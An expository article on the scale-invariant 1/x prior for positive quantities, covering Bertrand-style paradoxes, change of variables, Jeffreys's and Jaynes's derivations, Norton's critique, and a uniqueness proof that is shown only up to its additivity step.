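# The prior 1/x: scale invariance as a representation of total ignorance about a positive quantity

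## Measures on a positive quantity and how they change with its description

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a weighting of the possible values of an unknown quantity, and revises it as data come in. The 1/x prior applies to quantities that can only be positive, such as a length, a mass or a rate of decay. It gives equal weight to all intervals with the same ratio of endpoints, so the interval from 1 to 2 has the same weight as the one from 50 to 100. The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed it in the 1930s. Its defenders hold that it expresses total ignorance, because someone who knows nothing about a quantity, not even its order of magnitude, should use the same prior whatever the unit.

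### A cube with an unknown side

Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 1 and 3 cm, and we want the probability that it is at most 2 cm. If we spread probability evenly over the possible sides, the answer is 1/2, because 2 is halfway between 1 and 3. But the same cube has a volume between 1 and 27 cm³, and a side of at most 2 cm means a volume of at most 8 cm³. If we spread probability evenly over the possible volumes instead, the answer is (8 − 1)/(27 − 1) = 7/26, or about 0.27. The answers differ even though both calculations use the same information about the cube.

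In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrates the puzzle with a factory that makes iron cubes, a simple example of a family of paradoxes that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published a century earlier. The paradoxes challenge the principle of indifference, which says that alternatives are equally probable when there is no known reason to favour any of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its name. It is easy to apply to a short list of alternatives, but a cube's side can take any value in a range, so spreading probability evenly requires first choosing a quantity to spread it over.

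A cube's size can be described by its side, its volume, the area of a face, or the number of such cubes that fit in a row one centimetre long, which is 1 divided by the side. Van Fraassen credits Johannes von Kries with a version about a liquid, which also involves a reciprocal, since density is the reciprocal of the volume that a unit of mass fills.

| Description of the cube | Range | "Side at most 2 cm" becomes | Probability if uniform |
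|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes per centimetre, 1/s | 1/3 to 1 | at least 1/2 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Side, s | 1 to 3 | at most 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Face area, s² | 1 to 9 | at most 4 | 3/8 ≈ 0.38 |
| Volume, s³ | 1 to 27 | at most 8 | 7/26 ≈ 0.27 |

All four rows follow one formula. If the probability is uniform over sᵏ, the event has probability (2ᵏ − 1)/(3ᵏ − 1). This approaches 0 for large positive k and 1 for large negative k, and a suitable k gives any value in between except ln 2/ln 3, about 0.63. The formula approaches that value as k approaches 0, but k cannot equal 0, because s⁰ is 1 for every cube and so does not distinguish their sizes.

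### Measures, densities and the Jacobian factor

The problem is easier to see if we separate the weighting from the formula that describes it. A measure is a rule that gives a non-negative size to every interval, and to all other sets of values except some very irregular ones, so that the size of a union of countably many disjoint sets is the sum of their sizes. Length, area and volume are measures. A probability distribution is a measure with total size 1, a definition that comes from the axioms Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. Philosophers still disagree about whether probabilities must add up over infinitely many disjoint sets or only over finitely many.

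A density is a function f whose integral over any interval is the measure of that interval. It must be multiplied by a width to give a probability, so its value depends on the unit of width. The uniform distribution over sides from 1 to 3 cm has density 1/2 per centimetre. In milletres, the same distribution has density 1/20 per millimetre over a range of 20 mm. Every interval has the same probability in both units.

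The general rule comes from the same observation. Let y be a second description of x, with y = h(x) for some smooth increasing function h, and let x = g(y) be the way back. The values of x from a to b are the same possibilities as the values of y from h(a) to h(b), so the two intervals must have the same measure:

∫ f_Y(y) dy, from h(a) to h(b) = ∫ f_X(x) dx, from a to b.

Substituting x = g(y) on the right turns that side into the integral of f_X(g(y)) g′(y) over the same range of y as on the left. Since the equality holds for every choice of a and b, the two functions under the integral signs must agree:

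f_Y(y) = f_X(g(y)) · |g′(y)|.

The absolute value is needed for decreasing descriptions such as 1/s, which swap the endpoints of an interval. Mathematicians call |g′(y)| the Jacobian factor. It is the ratio of a small width in x to the corresponding width in y. *Reparameterization and Change of Variables*, part of the documentation for the statistical modelling language Stan, also distinguishes the thing from its description. A probability measure stays the same when the parameterization changes, but its density does not.

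For the cube, the way back from volume to side is s = v^(1/3), with derivative (1/3)v^(−2/3). The uniform density of 1/2 over sides therefore becomes

f_V(v) = 1/(6 v^(2/3)), for v from 1 to 27.

This density is nine times as high at 1 cm³ as at 27 cm³, and it gives volumes up to 8 cm³ a probability of exactly 1/2, the same as sides up to 2 cm. A uniform density of 1/26 over volumes becomes 3s²/26 over sides, which is nine times as high at 3 cm as at 1 cm. Spreading probability evenly over volumes therefore favors large sides quite heavily. The two uniform distributions give volumes up to 8 cm³ different probabilities, 0.50 and 0.27, because they are different measures.

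A uniform density stays uniform only when the Jacobian factor is constant, meaning that y = αx + β for some constants α and β. A change of unit or zero point has this form, but taking a square, cube or reciprocal does not, because equal steps in x do not produce equal steps in the result.

Assigning a uniform density to express complete ignorance gives different results for different parameters, and the rule comes with no criterion for choosing among them. The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1968) made this objection in *Prior Probabilities*. He noted that Bayes had suggested the rule for one particular case, and that Laplace used it to analyse astronomical data that led him to some of his most important discoveries.

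### A distribution on which the descriptions agree

The log-uniform distribution between 1 and 3 cm gives the side s the density 1/(s ln 3), which integrates to ln 3/ln 3 = 1 over that range. The probability that the side is at most 2 cm is then ln 2/ln 3, about 0.63. This is the only value that the table's formula cannot produce for any power of the side.

Carry this distribution over to volumes with the change-of-variables rule:

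f_V(v) = 1/(v^(1/3) ln 3) · (1/3) v^(−2/3) = 1/(3v ln 3) = 1/(v ln 27).

The result is again a log-uniform distribution, now on the range from 1 to 27. Someone who started with a log-uniform distribution over volumes, without ever considering sides, would have written down the same function. The probability of a volume of at most 8 cm³ is then ln 8/ln 27 = (3 ln 2)/(3 ln 3) = ln 2/ln 3, as before. Van Fraassen compares side and face area and gets 0.631 for both. The reciprocal also gives 0.631.

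If y = xᵏ, then dy/y = k dx/x, so changing from one power to another only multiplies dx/x by a constant, which cancels when one divides by the total. Kass and Wasserman report in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996) that this property was Jeffreys's chief justification for the density 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation σ, because the same rule applied to σ and to σ² leads to the same prior.

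This agreement holds when the quantity is raised to a power, but not when a constant is added to it. Suppose the cube sits in a box with half a centimetre of padding on every side, so that the box's edge, s + 1, lies between 2 and 4 cm. A log-uniform distribution for the edge gives "edge at most 3 cm" a probability of ln 1.5/ln 2, about 0.58. This is the same event as the side being at most 2 cm, which has a probability of ln 2/ln 3, about 0.63, under a log-uniform distribution for s. A well-known puzzle about a mixture of wine and water depends on a relation of this kind. The method also fails if the side could be anything from 0 to 3 cm, because the integral of 1/s would be infinite and 1/s could not be normalised, so van Fraassen applies it only to ranges that exclude zero.

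Even so, a single distribution gave one answer where the uniform rule gave four. The central question about the 1/x prior is whether this is more than a coincidence.

### From rescaling to shifting

The name "log-uniform" points to the mechanism. Let z = ln x, so that x = eᶻ and the Jacobian factor is eᶻ. The density 1/x becomes (1/eᶻ) · eᶻ = 1. On the scale of logarithms the measure dx/x is therefore ordinary length, and the mass of an interval from a to b is

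∫ dx/x, from a to b = ln b − ln a = ln(b/a).

Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, since ln(cx) = ln x + ln c. Going from centimetres to millimetres multiplies every length by 10, so it adds ln 10, about 2.30, to every logarithm. Rescaling shifts all logarithms by the same amount, which does not change the length of any interval of logarithms, so it does not change an interval's mass under dx/x. The interval from ca to cb has mass ln(cb/ca) = ln(b/a), the same as the interval from a to b. Constant multiples of dx/x are the only measures with finite mass on closed intervals that have this property.

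The measure dx/x gives every factor of ten the same mass. Its integral is ln 10 from 1 to 10 and also from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴¹. Every doubling has mass ln 2, about 0.69. A uniform density behaves very differently over a wide range. If a length lies between 1 mm and 1,000 mm, a uniform distribution puts about 90% of the probability above 100 mm and less than 1% below 10 mm, which is a strong opinion about the order of magnitude. The log-uniform distribution on the same range gives each of the three factors of ten a probability of 1/3. By everyday reckoning, as van Fraassen remarks, it favours values close to zero, since the interval from 1 to 10 mm gets the same probability as the much longer interval from 100 to 1,000 mm.

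Without the bounds, the total is infinite, because there are infinitely many factors of ten above 1 and infinitely many below it, and each contributes ln 10. Multiplying the density by a positive constant, however small, leaves the total infinite, because each factor of ten still contributes the same positive amount. The 1/x prior on all the positive numbers is therefore a measure but not a probability distribution.

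### Before and after the data

The word "prior" belongs to Bayes's theorem. In the terms that Whelan (2017), in *Bayesian Parameter Estimation*, uses, the prior is the distribution of the unknown quantity given only the background information, and the posterior is its distribution once the data are in. The likelihood connects them. It is the probability of the data actually observed, taken as a function of the unknown value, and there is no reason for it to integrate to 1 over those values. The theorem for an unknown θ and data y is

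posterior(θ) = likelihood(y given θ) · prior(θ) / ∫ likelihood(y given θ′) · prior(θ′) dθ′.

The denominator does not depend on θ. Its only job is to make the posterior integrate to 1.

Suppose an inspector judges the same cube by eye and calls it "small", as he does with 80% of cubes with sides up to 2 cm and 30% of larger ones. With the uniform prior on the side, the posterior probability that the side is at most 2 cm is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), about 0.73. With the uniform prior on the volume it is about 0.50, and with the log-uniform prior about 0.82. All three probabilities have risen, but one such judgement is weak evidence, so most of the original disagreement remains, though better data would reduce it.

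If one multiplies the prior by 5, the 5 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. The prior therefore has to be specified only up to a constant factor, so it can be improper, meaning that its total mass is infinite. The formula still yields a genuine probability distribution whenever the integral in the denominator is finite. Jeffreys used improper priors freely. He took a constant density over the whole line for a quantity that could be any real number, and 1/σ for a positive quantity. According to Kass and Wasserman, he did not think that this raised any fundamental difficulty, though many later writers have disagreed with him.

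A location parameter μ shifts the distribution of the data without changing its shape. The University of Helsinki's *The logic of uninformative improper prior for σ2* defines it as a parameter for which the distribution of x − μ does not depend on μ. A scale parameter σ stretches the distribution, so the distribution of x/σ does not depend on σ. The same physical quantity can be either one, depending on the measurement errors. If a ruler makes errors of the same typical size on every cube, the reading minus the true side has a fixed distribution, and the side is a location parameter. If an instrument makes errors in proportion to what it measures, say 5% either way, the reading divided by the true side has a fixed distribution, and the side is a scale parameter.

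Jaynes works with distributions that have both, whose density is

(1/σ) · h((x − μ)/σ),

where h is a fixed density. The factor 1/σ in front is a Jacobian factor: if u = (x − μ)/σ has density h, then du/dx = 1/σ. Doubling σ makes the curve twice as wide and half as high.

When μ is zero and the data are positive, x = σu, where the distribution of u is fixed. Taking logarithms gives ln x = ln σ + ln u, so ln σ is a location parameter for ln x. Jeffreys used a constant density for quantities that range over the whole line. If ln σ has such a density, the density of σ is proportional to the derivative of ln σ, which is 1/σ, and this is the 1/x prior applied to σ.

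## Why ignorance of a scale should survive a change of unit

A constant density for ln σ gives the 1/x prior for σ, but we still need a reason why someone who knows nothing about σ should spread weight evenly over its logarithm. Jeffreys and Jaynes both answered that ignorance ought to look the same under certain redescriptions of the problem. They disagreed about which redescriptions matter, and so about which quantities should get the 1/x prior.

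### Jeffreys on powers and dimensions

Jeffreys gave his reasons in *Theory of Probability* (second edition, 1948). He wanted a formal way to write down that a parameter is unknown. The prior, he wrote, "must say nothing about the value of the parameter" except the limits between which it has to lie. It does not describe how often parameters of that kind fall in one range or another. In Jeffreys's view, later writers mistook the uniform density of Bayes and Laplace for an essential part of the theory, when the theory could use other priors too. When the uniform density led to contradictions, many of them rejected prior probabilities altogether.

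He had in mind contradictions like that of the cube, which arise because someone who knows nothing about a parameter knows nothing about its powers either. His examples came from measurement. Density and its reciprocal, specific volume (the volume per unit mass), describe a substance equally well. Some methods of measuring the electron's charge give e and others give e². Statisticians usually describe the scatter of measurements by the standard error σ, but they could just as well use the precision constant 1/(σ√2).

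Jeffreys's solution was a prior proportional to dv/v for an unknown v, which keeps its form when v is replaced by any power of v, as the log-uniform distribution did for the cube. The rule also works when v is known to lie between bounds, which Jeffreys thought was the usual situation in practice. Someone who chooses an instrument already has a rough idea of the standard error, since the instrument must read more finely than the error and cover more than the likely spread of the observations. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2009), Lhoste had given the same argument from powers in 1923.

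Jeffreys called dv/v the only rule that is invariant for powers. Taken by itself, this is not quite right. Consider the density (ln v)²/v, and let w = v³. Then ln v = (ln w)/3 and dv/v = dw/(3w), so

(ln v)² dv/v = (1/27) (ln w)² dw/w.

Only the constant has changed, as with dv/v. But this density vanishes at v = 1. Someone using it for a length in centimetres would treat 1 cm as special, while someone using inches would treat 1 inch as special. Invariance under powers does not exclude such a prior, so the case for 1/x also needs a premise about units.

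Jeffreys argued separately that if we know only that a physical magnitude v, such as a length, is positive, its prior density must have the form A vⁿ. The ratio of two probabilities must be a plain number, so the density cannot contain an expression like sin v, because "the sine of a length means nothing". Introducing another length a would give sin(v/a) a meaning, but the prior would then fix the probability that v is less than a. If we know a, this contradicts the assumption that we know nothing about v except its sign. If we do not know a, we need a rule for expressing ignorance of a, which is the original problem. The density may therefore contain no magnitude except v, which leaves only powers of v. This also rules out (ln v)²/v, since the logarithm of a length makes sense only relative to some unit.

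The argument from dimensions leaves the exponent n open, so Jeffreys fixed it by comparing the masses below and above an arbitrary value a. If n is greater than −1, as it is for the uniform density, the mass below a is finite and the mass above it is infinite. After dividing by the total, the probability that v is less than a is zero, however large a is. Someone who claimed to know nothing about a length would then be certain that it exceeds a light year. If n is less than −1, they would be certain that it is smaller than an atom. Both masses are infinite only when n = −1, and their ratio is then indeterminate. Jeffreys thought ignorance requires this, because the prior then assigns no value to the probability that v is less than a.

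Robert and colleagues call this argument indefensible and trace several of Jeffreys's difficulties to his treating a measure of infinite mass as a probability distribution. Part of the argument survives if we keep all the masses finite. A uniform density from 0 to L puts a fraction a/L of the probability below a, which tends to 0 as L grows, so the bias towards large values is real. A density proportional to 1/v from ε to L puts the fraction ln(a/ε)/ln(L/ε) below a. As L grows, this fraction tends to 1/2 if ε = 1/L and to 3/4 if ε = 1/L³. The limit depends on how ε changes with L, but not on a. So Jeffreys was right that the 1/x prior singles out no value of a, although an indeterminate ratio of infinities is a poor way to show it.

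Powers are also only one way to redescribe a positive quantity. The variable u = eᵛ − 1 is positive whenever v is, and a density 1/u for u becomes eᵛ/(eᵛ − 1) for v. This is close to 1/v when v is small but levels off at 1 when v is large. Robert and colleagues fault Jeffreys for missing this limitation of his argument, though they grant that powers matter more to a physicist than functions such as the arctangent, because a power of a magnitude has a meaningful unit.

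### The same information, the same prior

Jaynes thought the power rule was a step in the right direction but addressed the wrong question. No prior can keep its form under every change of parameter, and none has to, because the Jacobian factor already converts a prior from one parameter to another without changing its content. It remains to decide which parameter should have the density 1/x.

Jaynes began from a principle he called the basic desideratum: two problems with the same prior information call for the same prior probabilities. He thought it "psychologically impossible to quarrel with", and worried only that it might look too trivial to have consequences. But his own paper describes a group that rejects it. The personalistic school, whose best-known member was the statistician Leonard Savage, holds that two reasonable people with the same information may have different priors. Jaynes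 replied that this view belongs to psychology, and that a scientific prior should depend on the information and not on who holds it. Every later step relies on the desideratum, so a reader who sides with Savage need not accept the rest of the argument. The desideratum also assumes that the information picks out one prior, which is a lot to assume when the information is as thin as "we know nothing about the scale".

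Jaynes distinguished his principle from the principle of indifference, which compares events, by asking when two problems are equivalent. He thought we could determine this from the statement of a problem, without relying on intuition.

He reasoned that if a change of scale could make the problem look different to someone in any way, that person must have known something about the absolute scale. He therefore defined complete ignorance of a scale as a state of knowledge that a change of scale does not alter. This condition can be turned into an equation.

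### Two observers with different watches

Suppose that events occur at random with a constant average rate λ, like the clicks of a Geiger counter near a long-lived radioactive source. The probability of exactly n events in a time t is

e^(−λt) (λt)ⁿ / n!.

Two observers, Mr. X and Mr. X′, watch the same source, and neither knows anything about the rate of events. Their watches run at different speeds, so an interval that lasts t for X lasts t′ for X′, with t = qt′. If X counts in seconds and X′ in minutes, then q = 60. Because they are observing the same process, they must expect the same number of events in that interval, so λt = λ′t′ and λ′ = qλ. For example, one event per second is 60 events per minute.

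Let f be the prior density of X and g that of X′. The change-of-variables rule relates them:

f(λ) dλ = g(λ′) dλ′, and therefore f(λ) = q g(qλ).

This is the agreement condition. Jaynes then argued that both men are completely ignorant, that they are in the same state of knowledge, and that by the desideratum f and g must be the same function. This is the symmetry condition. Putting the two together gives

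f(λ) = q f(qλ).

Setting λ = 1 in the equation gives f(q) = f(1)/q, and since q can be any positive number, f(λ) = constant/λ. Substituting this back confirms the solution, because q · 1/(qλ) = 1/λ. One particular pair of watches gives only one value of q, but the equation has to hold for every q, so the observers represent every possible choice of unit.

Muller (1980), at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, reproduced this derivation for physicists in *Un nouveau regard sur les probabilités a priori*. He thought Jaynes had probably solved the problem of prior distributions once and for all, and he dismissed the prior's infinite total mass as a small defect with no effect on the posterior.

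Suppose X and X′ both use the density e^(−λ) for the rate λ of the same source, but X measures it per second and X′ per minute. X′ gives a probability of 1 − e^(−1), about 0.63, to a rate below 1 per minute. That is 1/60 per second, so X gives the same event a probability of 1 − e^(−1/60), less than 0.02. They disagree even though they have the same information. The 1/x prior avoids this because the mass of a range depends only on the ratio of its endpoints, which does not change with the unit.

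In the case of the watches, only the condition that f equals g restricts the prior. Agreement holds for any prior, since it only translates a density from one unit to the other. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) makes this point about a related argument of Jaynes's, on the length of a chord drawn at random in a circle. There too, the relation between the densities of two observers who use different scales holds whether or not the system is scale invariant, and only a further appeal to indifference restricts the density.

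### An unknown chance of success

Jaynes's third example has no units. Each trial of an experiment succeeds with unknown probability θ, and the problem is to find a prior for θ between 0 and 1. Bayes and Laplace used the uniform density.

Jaynes imagined a large population whose members each hold a definite opinion about the probability of success, with f(θ) describing how the opinions are distributed. They differ because they have read different newspapers. Then everyone receives the same new piece of evidence E and revises by Bayes's theorem. Let a be the probability of E given success divided by its probability given failure. A person who held θ now holds

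θ′ = aθ / (1 − θ + aθ).

The formula becomes much simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Since 1 − θ′ = (1 − θ)/(1 − θ + aθ), the new odds are

θ′/(1 − θ′) = a · θ/(1 − θ).

Evidence multiplies everyone's odds by a, just as a change of watch multiplies every rate by q. Jaynes defined total confusion as the state in which the population as a whole learns nothing, so that after the evidence each range of opinions contains as many people as before. This means that the measure on the odds does not change when all the odds are multiplied by a constant, which is scale invariance. With ω = θ/(1 − θ) for the odds, the measure is therefore dω/ω. To return to θ, use dω/dθ = 1/(1 − θ)²:

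dω/ω = (1 − θ)/θ · dθ/(1 − θ)² = dθ / (θ(1 − θ)).

Jaynes reached the same density without introducing the odds as a variable. Differentiating the condition a f(θ′) = (1 − θ + aθ)² f(θ) with respect to a at a = 1 gives θ(1 − θ) f′(θ) = (2θ − 1) f(θ), whose solution is a constant over θ(1 − θ). *Applications of the Beta Distribution Part 1* (2013) extends the identity by setting u = ln ω, which turns the measure into du. The prior on the chance, the 1/x prior on the odds and the uniform prior on the logarithm of the odds are therefore the same measure written in different variables.

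Suppose the evidence has a = 4, so it multiplies everyone's odds by 4. People at 0.2 have odds of 1/4, which become 1, so they move to 0.5. People at 0.5 move to 0.8, and people at 0.8 move to about 0.94. Everyone between 0.2 and 0.5 is now between 0.5 and 0.8, so for the population to look the same as before, those two ranges must hold equal numbers of people. The much narrower range from 0.8 to 0.94 must hold the same number. Each range has mass ln 4. No finite population of undecided people could meet this condition, because its most optimistic member would move to an opinion that nobody held before.

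The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had already suggested this prior, and Jeffreys had considered and rejected it. One of his objections was that the odds are not the only function of θ that maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the positive numbers. Another is −ln(1 − θ), and giving that quantity the 1/x prior leads to a different density for θ. Jaynes's derivation gives a reason to apply the 1/x prior to the odds, since evidence multiplies them by a constant but has no such simple effect on −ln(1 − θ).

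Jeffreys also thought that the prior 1/(θ(1 − θ)) puts too much weight on the extremes, since after a sample all of one type it gives probability 1 to the whole population being of that type. Jaynes counted similar behaviour in its favour. If one small sample from a jar of an unknown compound dissolves in water, we conclude that all of it will dissolve, whereas the uniform prior gives the next sample a probability of only 2/3. Since 1/(θ(1 − θ)) yields a uniform posterior after one success and one failure, Jaynes read the uniform prior as describing someone who has already seen both results. The uniform prior then suits a person who knows that both outcomes are possible.

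The derivation still has weak points. It assumes that the evidence has the same factor a for everybody, although people who have read different newspapers might well disagree about how strongly E points to success. Jaynes also lets the population "coalesce again into a single mind" at the end. This is a large step, because evidence changes each person's θ in the population, whereas for a single statistician θ is one unknown number and evidence only reweights its possible values. A crowd whose opinions keep the same distribution after every piece of evidence is an odd model for one person who is about to learn from data.

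### Positive quantities that are not scales

If the 1/x prior belongs to whatever quantity the problem's equivalences rescale, then being positive cannot be enough to earn it. Jaynes showed this with a location parameter μ, which may be any real number and for which a uniform density expresses ignorance, because a shift of the origin turns the problem into an equivalent one. Define a positive number θ by

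μ = θ − 1/θ.

As θ runs from 0 to infinity, μ = θ − 1/θ increases over the whole real line, so θ and μ are two parametrizations of the same quantity. The uniform measure dμ becomes (1 + 1/θ²) dθ, which is not proportional to dθ/θ. The θ-interval from 1/2 to 2 corresponds to μ from −1.5 to 1.5 and has mass 3. The interval from 2 to 8 has the same ratio of endpoints, but it corresponds to μ from 1.5 to 7.875 and has mass 6.375. The 1/x prior gives both intervals mass ln 4.

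The reason is that shifting μ does not multiply θ by a constant. A shift of 1.5 takes θ from 1/2 to 1 and from 1 to 2, but from 2 to about 3.3. If we had defined θ as e^μ, every shift of μ would have rescaled θ, and the uniform density for μ would have given θ the 1/x prior. Both definitions make θ positive, but equivalent problems correspond to rescaled values of θ only under the exponential one.

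Jaynes's example counts against only part of Jeffreys's case. The equation μ = θ − 1/θ makes sense only if θ is a pure number, since one cannot subtract the reciprocal of a length from a length. The example therefore doesn't affect his argument from dimensions, which concerns physical magnitudes. But Jeffreys extended dv/v to every quantity known only to lie between 0 and infinity, because he thought a different rule for the remaining cases would be an unnecessary postulate. Jaynes's example is a counterexample to that extension.

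Jaynes's own criterion also has a drawback, which is that whether the side of a cube counts as a scale parameter depends on the instrument. If the errors are proportional to the side, multiplying both the data and the side by c gives a problem with the same sampling distribution, and an ignorant person cannot tell the two problems apart. If the errors have a known size of, say, 1 mm, the same rescaling changes the problem, because the errors would then be c mm. So the prior that expresses ignorance of the side is 1/s with the first instrument and roughly constant with the second, although the cube and our knowledge of it are the same. Jaynes accepted that the sampling distribution is part of what an ignorant person knows. On his account, then, the 1/x prior expresses ignorance about a quantity within a particular inference. Someone who wants a single prior for the side before choosing an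 instrument needs a different criterion.

### What the two observers know

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, objects to the symmetry condition itself. He accepts that a state of ignorance should stay the same when we pass between two perfectly symmetric descriptions, but he counts descriptions as perfectly symmetric only if they cover the same possibilities, relabelling alone turns one into the other, and the same relabelling turns the second back into the first.

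His example is a glass of water and wine in which the ratio x of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water, x′ = 1/x, lies in the same range. The description stays the same if we swap the words "water" and "wine" and replace x by x′, and the inverse has the same form, x = 1/x′. Any reason for a belief about x therefore has a counterpart for x′, so the prior must satisfy p(1/x)(1/x) = p(x)x. The density 1/(x ln 4) satisfies this condition, but so do infinitely many others.

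The two watches do not meet Norton's standard. If X measures in minutes and X′ in seconds, both know that X's number for any duration is one sixtieth of the other's, and swapping their names does not remove that difference. Norton says Jaynes is simply wrong to claim that the two men are in the same state of knowledge. He allows that it is plausible to think the difference too slight to matter, but that is weaker than a perfect symmetry.

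Norton's treatment of shifts can partly answer this objection. He accepts shifts of the real line, even though applying a shift twice does not restore the original value, because a shift combines two reflections that each do. The map x″ = −x followed by x′ = −1 − x″ takes x to x − 1. Similarly, a rescaling combines two inversions that each undo themselves, since x″ = 1/x followed by x′ = q/x″ takes x to qx. But an inversion turns a time into a rate, so using it requires Jeffreys's premise that someone ignorant of a quantity is equally ignorant of its reciprocal. Still, if such a decomposition is enough to justify shifts, the form of the transformation is no reason to treat rescalings differently.

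Hiding the units would remove Norton's asymmetry, but the two observers would then no longer have to agree about events. Suppose each man knows only that λ is a rate in some unit of time, and neither knows how his unit compares with the other's. Their information is exactly alike, so the desideratum yields f = g. But X cannot tell that his range from 1 to 2 is the other's range from 60 to 120, and two people can consistently give different probabilities to one event if they do not know that it is the same event. Once they learn q, they have to agree, but the asymmetry returns. Jaynes's argument needs both f = g and agreement about events, and it gets them together only if learning q changes neither man's prior.

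This premise is natural if comparing the watches reveals nothing about the source, but it is also strong, because no prior with finite total mass can satisfy it for every q. If the two men each use the density e^(−λ) without knowing how their units compare, their priors do not conflict until they learn that q is 60. At least one of them must then revise. Each had put a probability of 0.63 on a rate below 1 in his own unit, and so had treated the unit as a rough guide to the size of the rate. That is often sensible, since people who measure something in years have usually noticed that it is slow. The argument for 1/x requires someone for whom the choice of unit is no guide at all, and for such a person the premise holds by Jaynes's definition of ignorance. The definition does not settle whether anyone is ever in that position.

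Kass and Wasserman give a version of the invariance argument that does not depend on what the observers know. One statistician records X, which has a normal distribution centred on an unknown value, and another records X + a. Both have the same formal model, so a rule that chooses priors from the model alone should give them the same prior. For a scale, the second statistician would record cX. This version makes the symmetry condition much easier to defend, but it describes how a consistent rule behaves, so we need a further reason to think that the resulting prior expresses ignorance.

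### Changing the unit and changing the quantity

Scale invariance can mean that beliefs about a quantity stay the same when we express it in another unit, or when we make the quantity itself larger or smaller. Derivations of the 1/x prior often treat these as the same requirement. *Bayesian approach to superstatistics*, which follows a textbook by Sivia, says the change of scale could be simply a change of units, then describes it as stretching or shrinking the quantity. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) requires invariance under a change in the parameter's size, while *Idiosyncrasy as an explanation for power laws in nature* (2013) refers to a change of units that leaves the statement of the problem unchanged.

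Being able to convert our beliefs between units is different from having the same prior in every unit, as a person's height shows. We can express our beliefs about a height in centimetres or inches without changing them. But the 1/x prior would make a height between 10 and 20 metres as likely as one between 1 and 2 metres, which we do not believe. We can change the units of any quantity, even one we know a great deal about, so the possibility of changing them cannot by itself support the 1/x prior. Nuclear TALENT's *Assigning probabilities (I)*, a set of course notes for physicists, gives the necessary condition for the parallel case of a shift, which is that the prior information must contain nothing that breaks the symmetry.

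Under that condition, the first demand leads to the second. If our information refers to no particular length, it is the same in centimetres as in inches, so by the desideratum the density must be the same function of the number in both units. The interval from 1 to 2 inches then has the same mass as the interval from 1 to 2 centimetres. Because these intervals cover different lengths, we have moved from a statement about notation to one about the world, that a length is as likely to fall in one range as in a copy of that range 2.54 times as large. This step relies on the assumption that we know of no length with which to compare the unknown one.

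For quantities without units, we have to apply the second demand directly. Odds are pure numbers, and Jaynes's argument about them relies on evidence that changes people's opinions, not on a change in how those opinions are written. The ratio of two masses is also a pure number, but if we know nothing about the scale of one of the masses, rescaling that mass leaves our state of knowledge unchanged and multiplies the ratio by a constant.

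The demands also hold over different ranges of scale. Switching the unit of length from atomic radii to galactic diameters changes none of our beliefs about a piece of string, but making the string itself longer by the same factor would. Jaynes conceded that no problem of earthly concern stays the same when its scale changes from the size of an atom to the size of our galaxy. He described complete ignorance as an idealisation, and compared those who reject it to someone who rejects Euclidean geometry because physical points do not exist. In practice, he held, the equation f(λ) = q f(qλ) applies within the range over which we are ignorant. If that range has definite ends, the result is the log-uniform distribution.

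## Proof that only the density 1/x is unchanged by every rescaling

Jaynes derived the 1/x prior by assuming that an ignorant person's prior has a density and then solving an equation for that density. This left open whether a measure without a density could also be unchanged by every rescaling. The following theorem answers that question.

Let μ be a measure on the positive numbers such that

- μ([a, b]) is finite whenever a is greater than 0 and b is finite, and
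- μ(cA) = μ(A) for every set A and every c greater than 0.

Then there is a constant k ≥ 0 such that, for every set A,

μ(A) = k ∫ dx/x, over A.

Here cA is the set of all products cx with x in A, and A can be any Borel set. The Borel sets are those generated from intervals by countable unions, countable intersections and complements. A measure is called locally finite if it gives finite mass to all the closed intervals [a, b] above. When k = 0, the measure gives every set mass 0, so it is useless as a prior.

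### The short argument and its gap

Suppose first that μ has a density f. Scale invariance then gives the same equation that Jaynes found for his two observers:

f(x) = c f(cx).

As he did, we can put x = 1 and get f(c) = f(1)/c.

However, a measure does not determine its density at every point, because changing f at a single point leaves every integral unchanged. For example, let f(x) = 1/x except at x = 1, where f(1) = 5. This f is still a density for the measure dx/x, but setting x = 1 in f(x) = c f(cx) gives f(c) = 5/c, which is wrong for every c except 1. Invariance only guarantees the equation for almost every x, meaning for all x outside a set of length zero, and this set can vary with c. Here the equation fails at 1 and 1/2 when c = 2, and at 1 and 1/3 when c = 3.

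We can repair the argument by choosing x more carefully. For each c, the equation fails only on a set of x of length zero, so the pairs (x, c) for which it fails have area zero in the plane. Fubini's theorem lets us slice this set in the other direction, so for almost every x the equation holds for almost every c. Pick one such x₀. Then f(cx₀) = f(x₀)/c for almost every c, and substituting y = cx₀ gives f(y) = x₀f(x₀)/y for almost every y. The density is therefore a constant divided by y, except on a set of length zero, which affects no integral.

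This still assumes that a density exists. Some measures have no density because they put positive mass on single points. Others put no mass on any single point but spread all of it over a set of length zero. The standard example is the Cantor distribution, which we get by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever, and spreading probability evenly over what is left. To exclude both kinds, we have to work with the measure itself.

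### The proof for any measure

For t ≥ 0, let

G(t) = μ([1, eᵗ)),

the mass of the numbers from 1 up to but not including eᵗ. Leaving out the right endpoint lets neighbouring intervals fit together without overlapping. Now split the interval from 1 to e^(s+t) at eˢ:

[1, e^(s+t)) = [1, eˢ) ∪ [eˢ, e^(s+t)).

The piece on the right is the interval [1, eᵗ) with every number multiplied by eˢ, so by invariance it has mass G(t). Adding the masses gives

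G(s + t) = G(s) + G(t).

Let k = G(1), which is finite because [1, e) lies inside the closed interval [1, e]. Because G is additive, writing n as a sum of n ones gives G(n) = nk. Writing 1 as a sum of n copies of 1/n gives nG(1/n) = k, so G(1/n) = k/n. Adding m copies of 1/n then gives G(m/n) = km/n for every fraction m/n.

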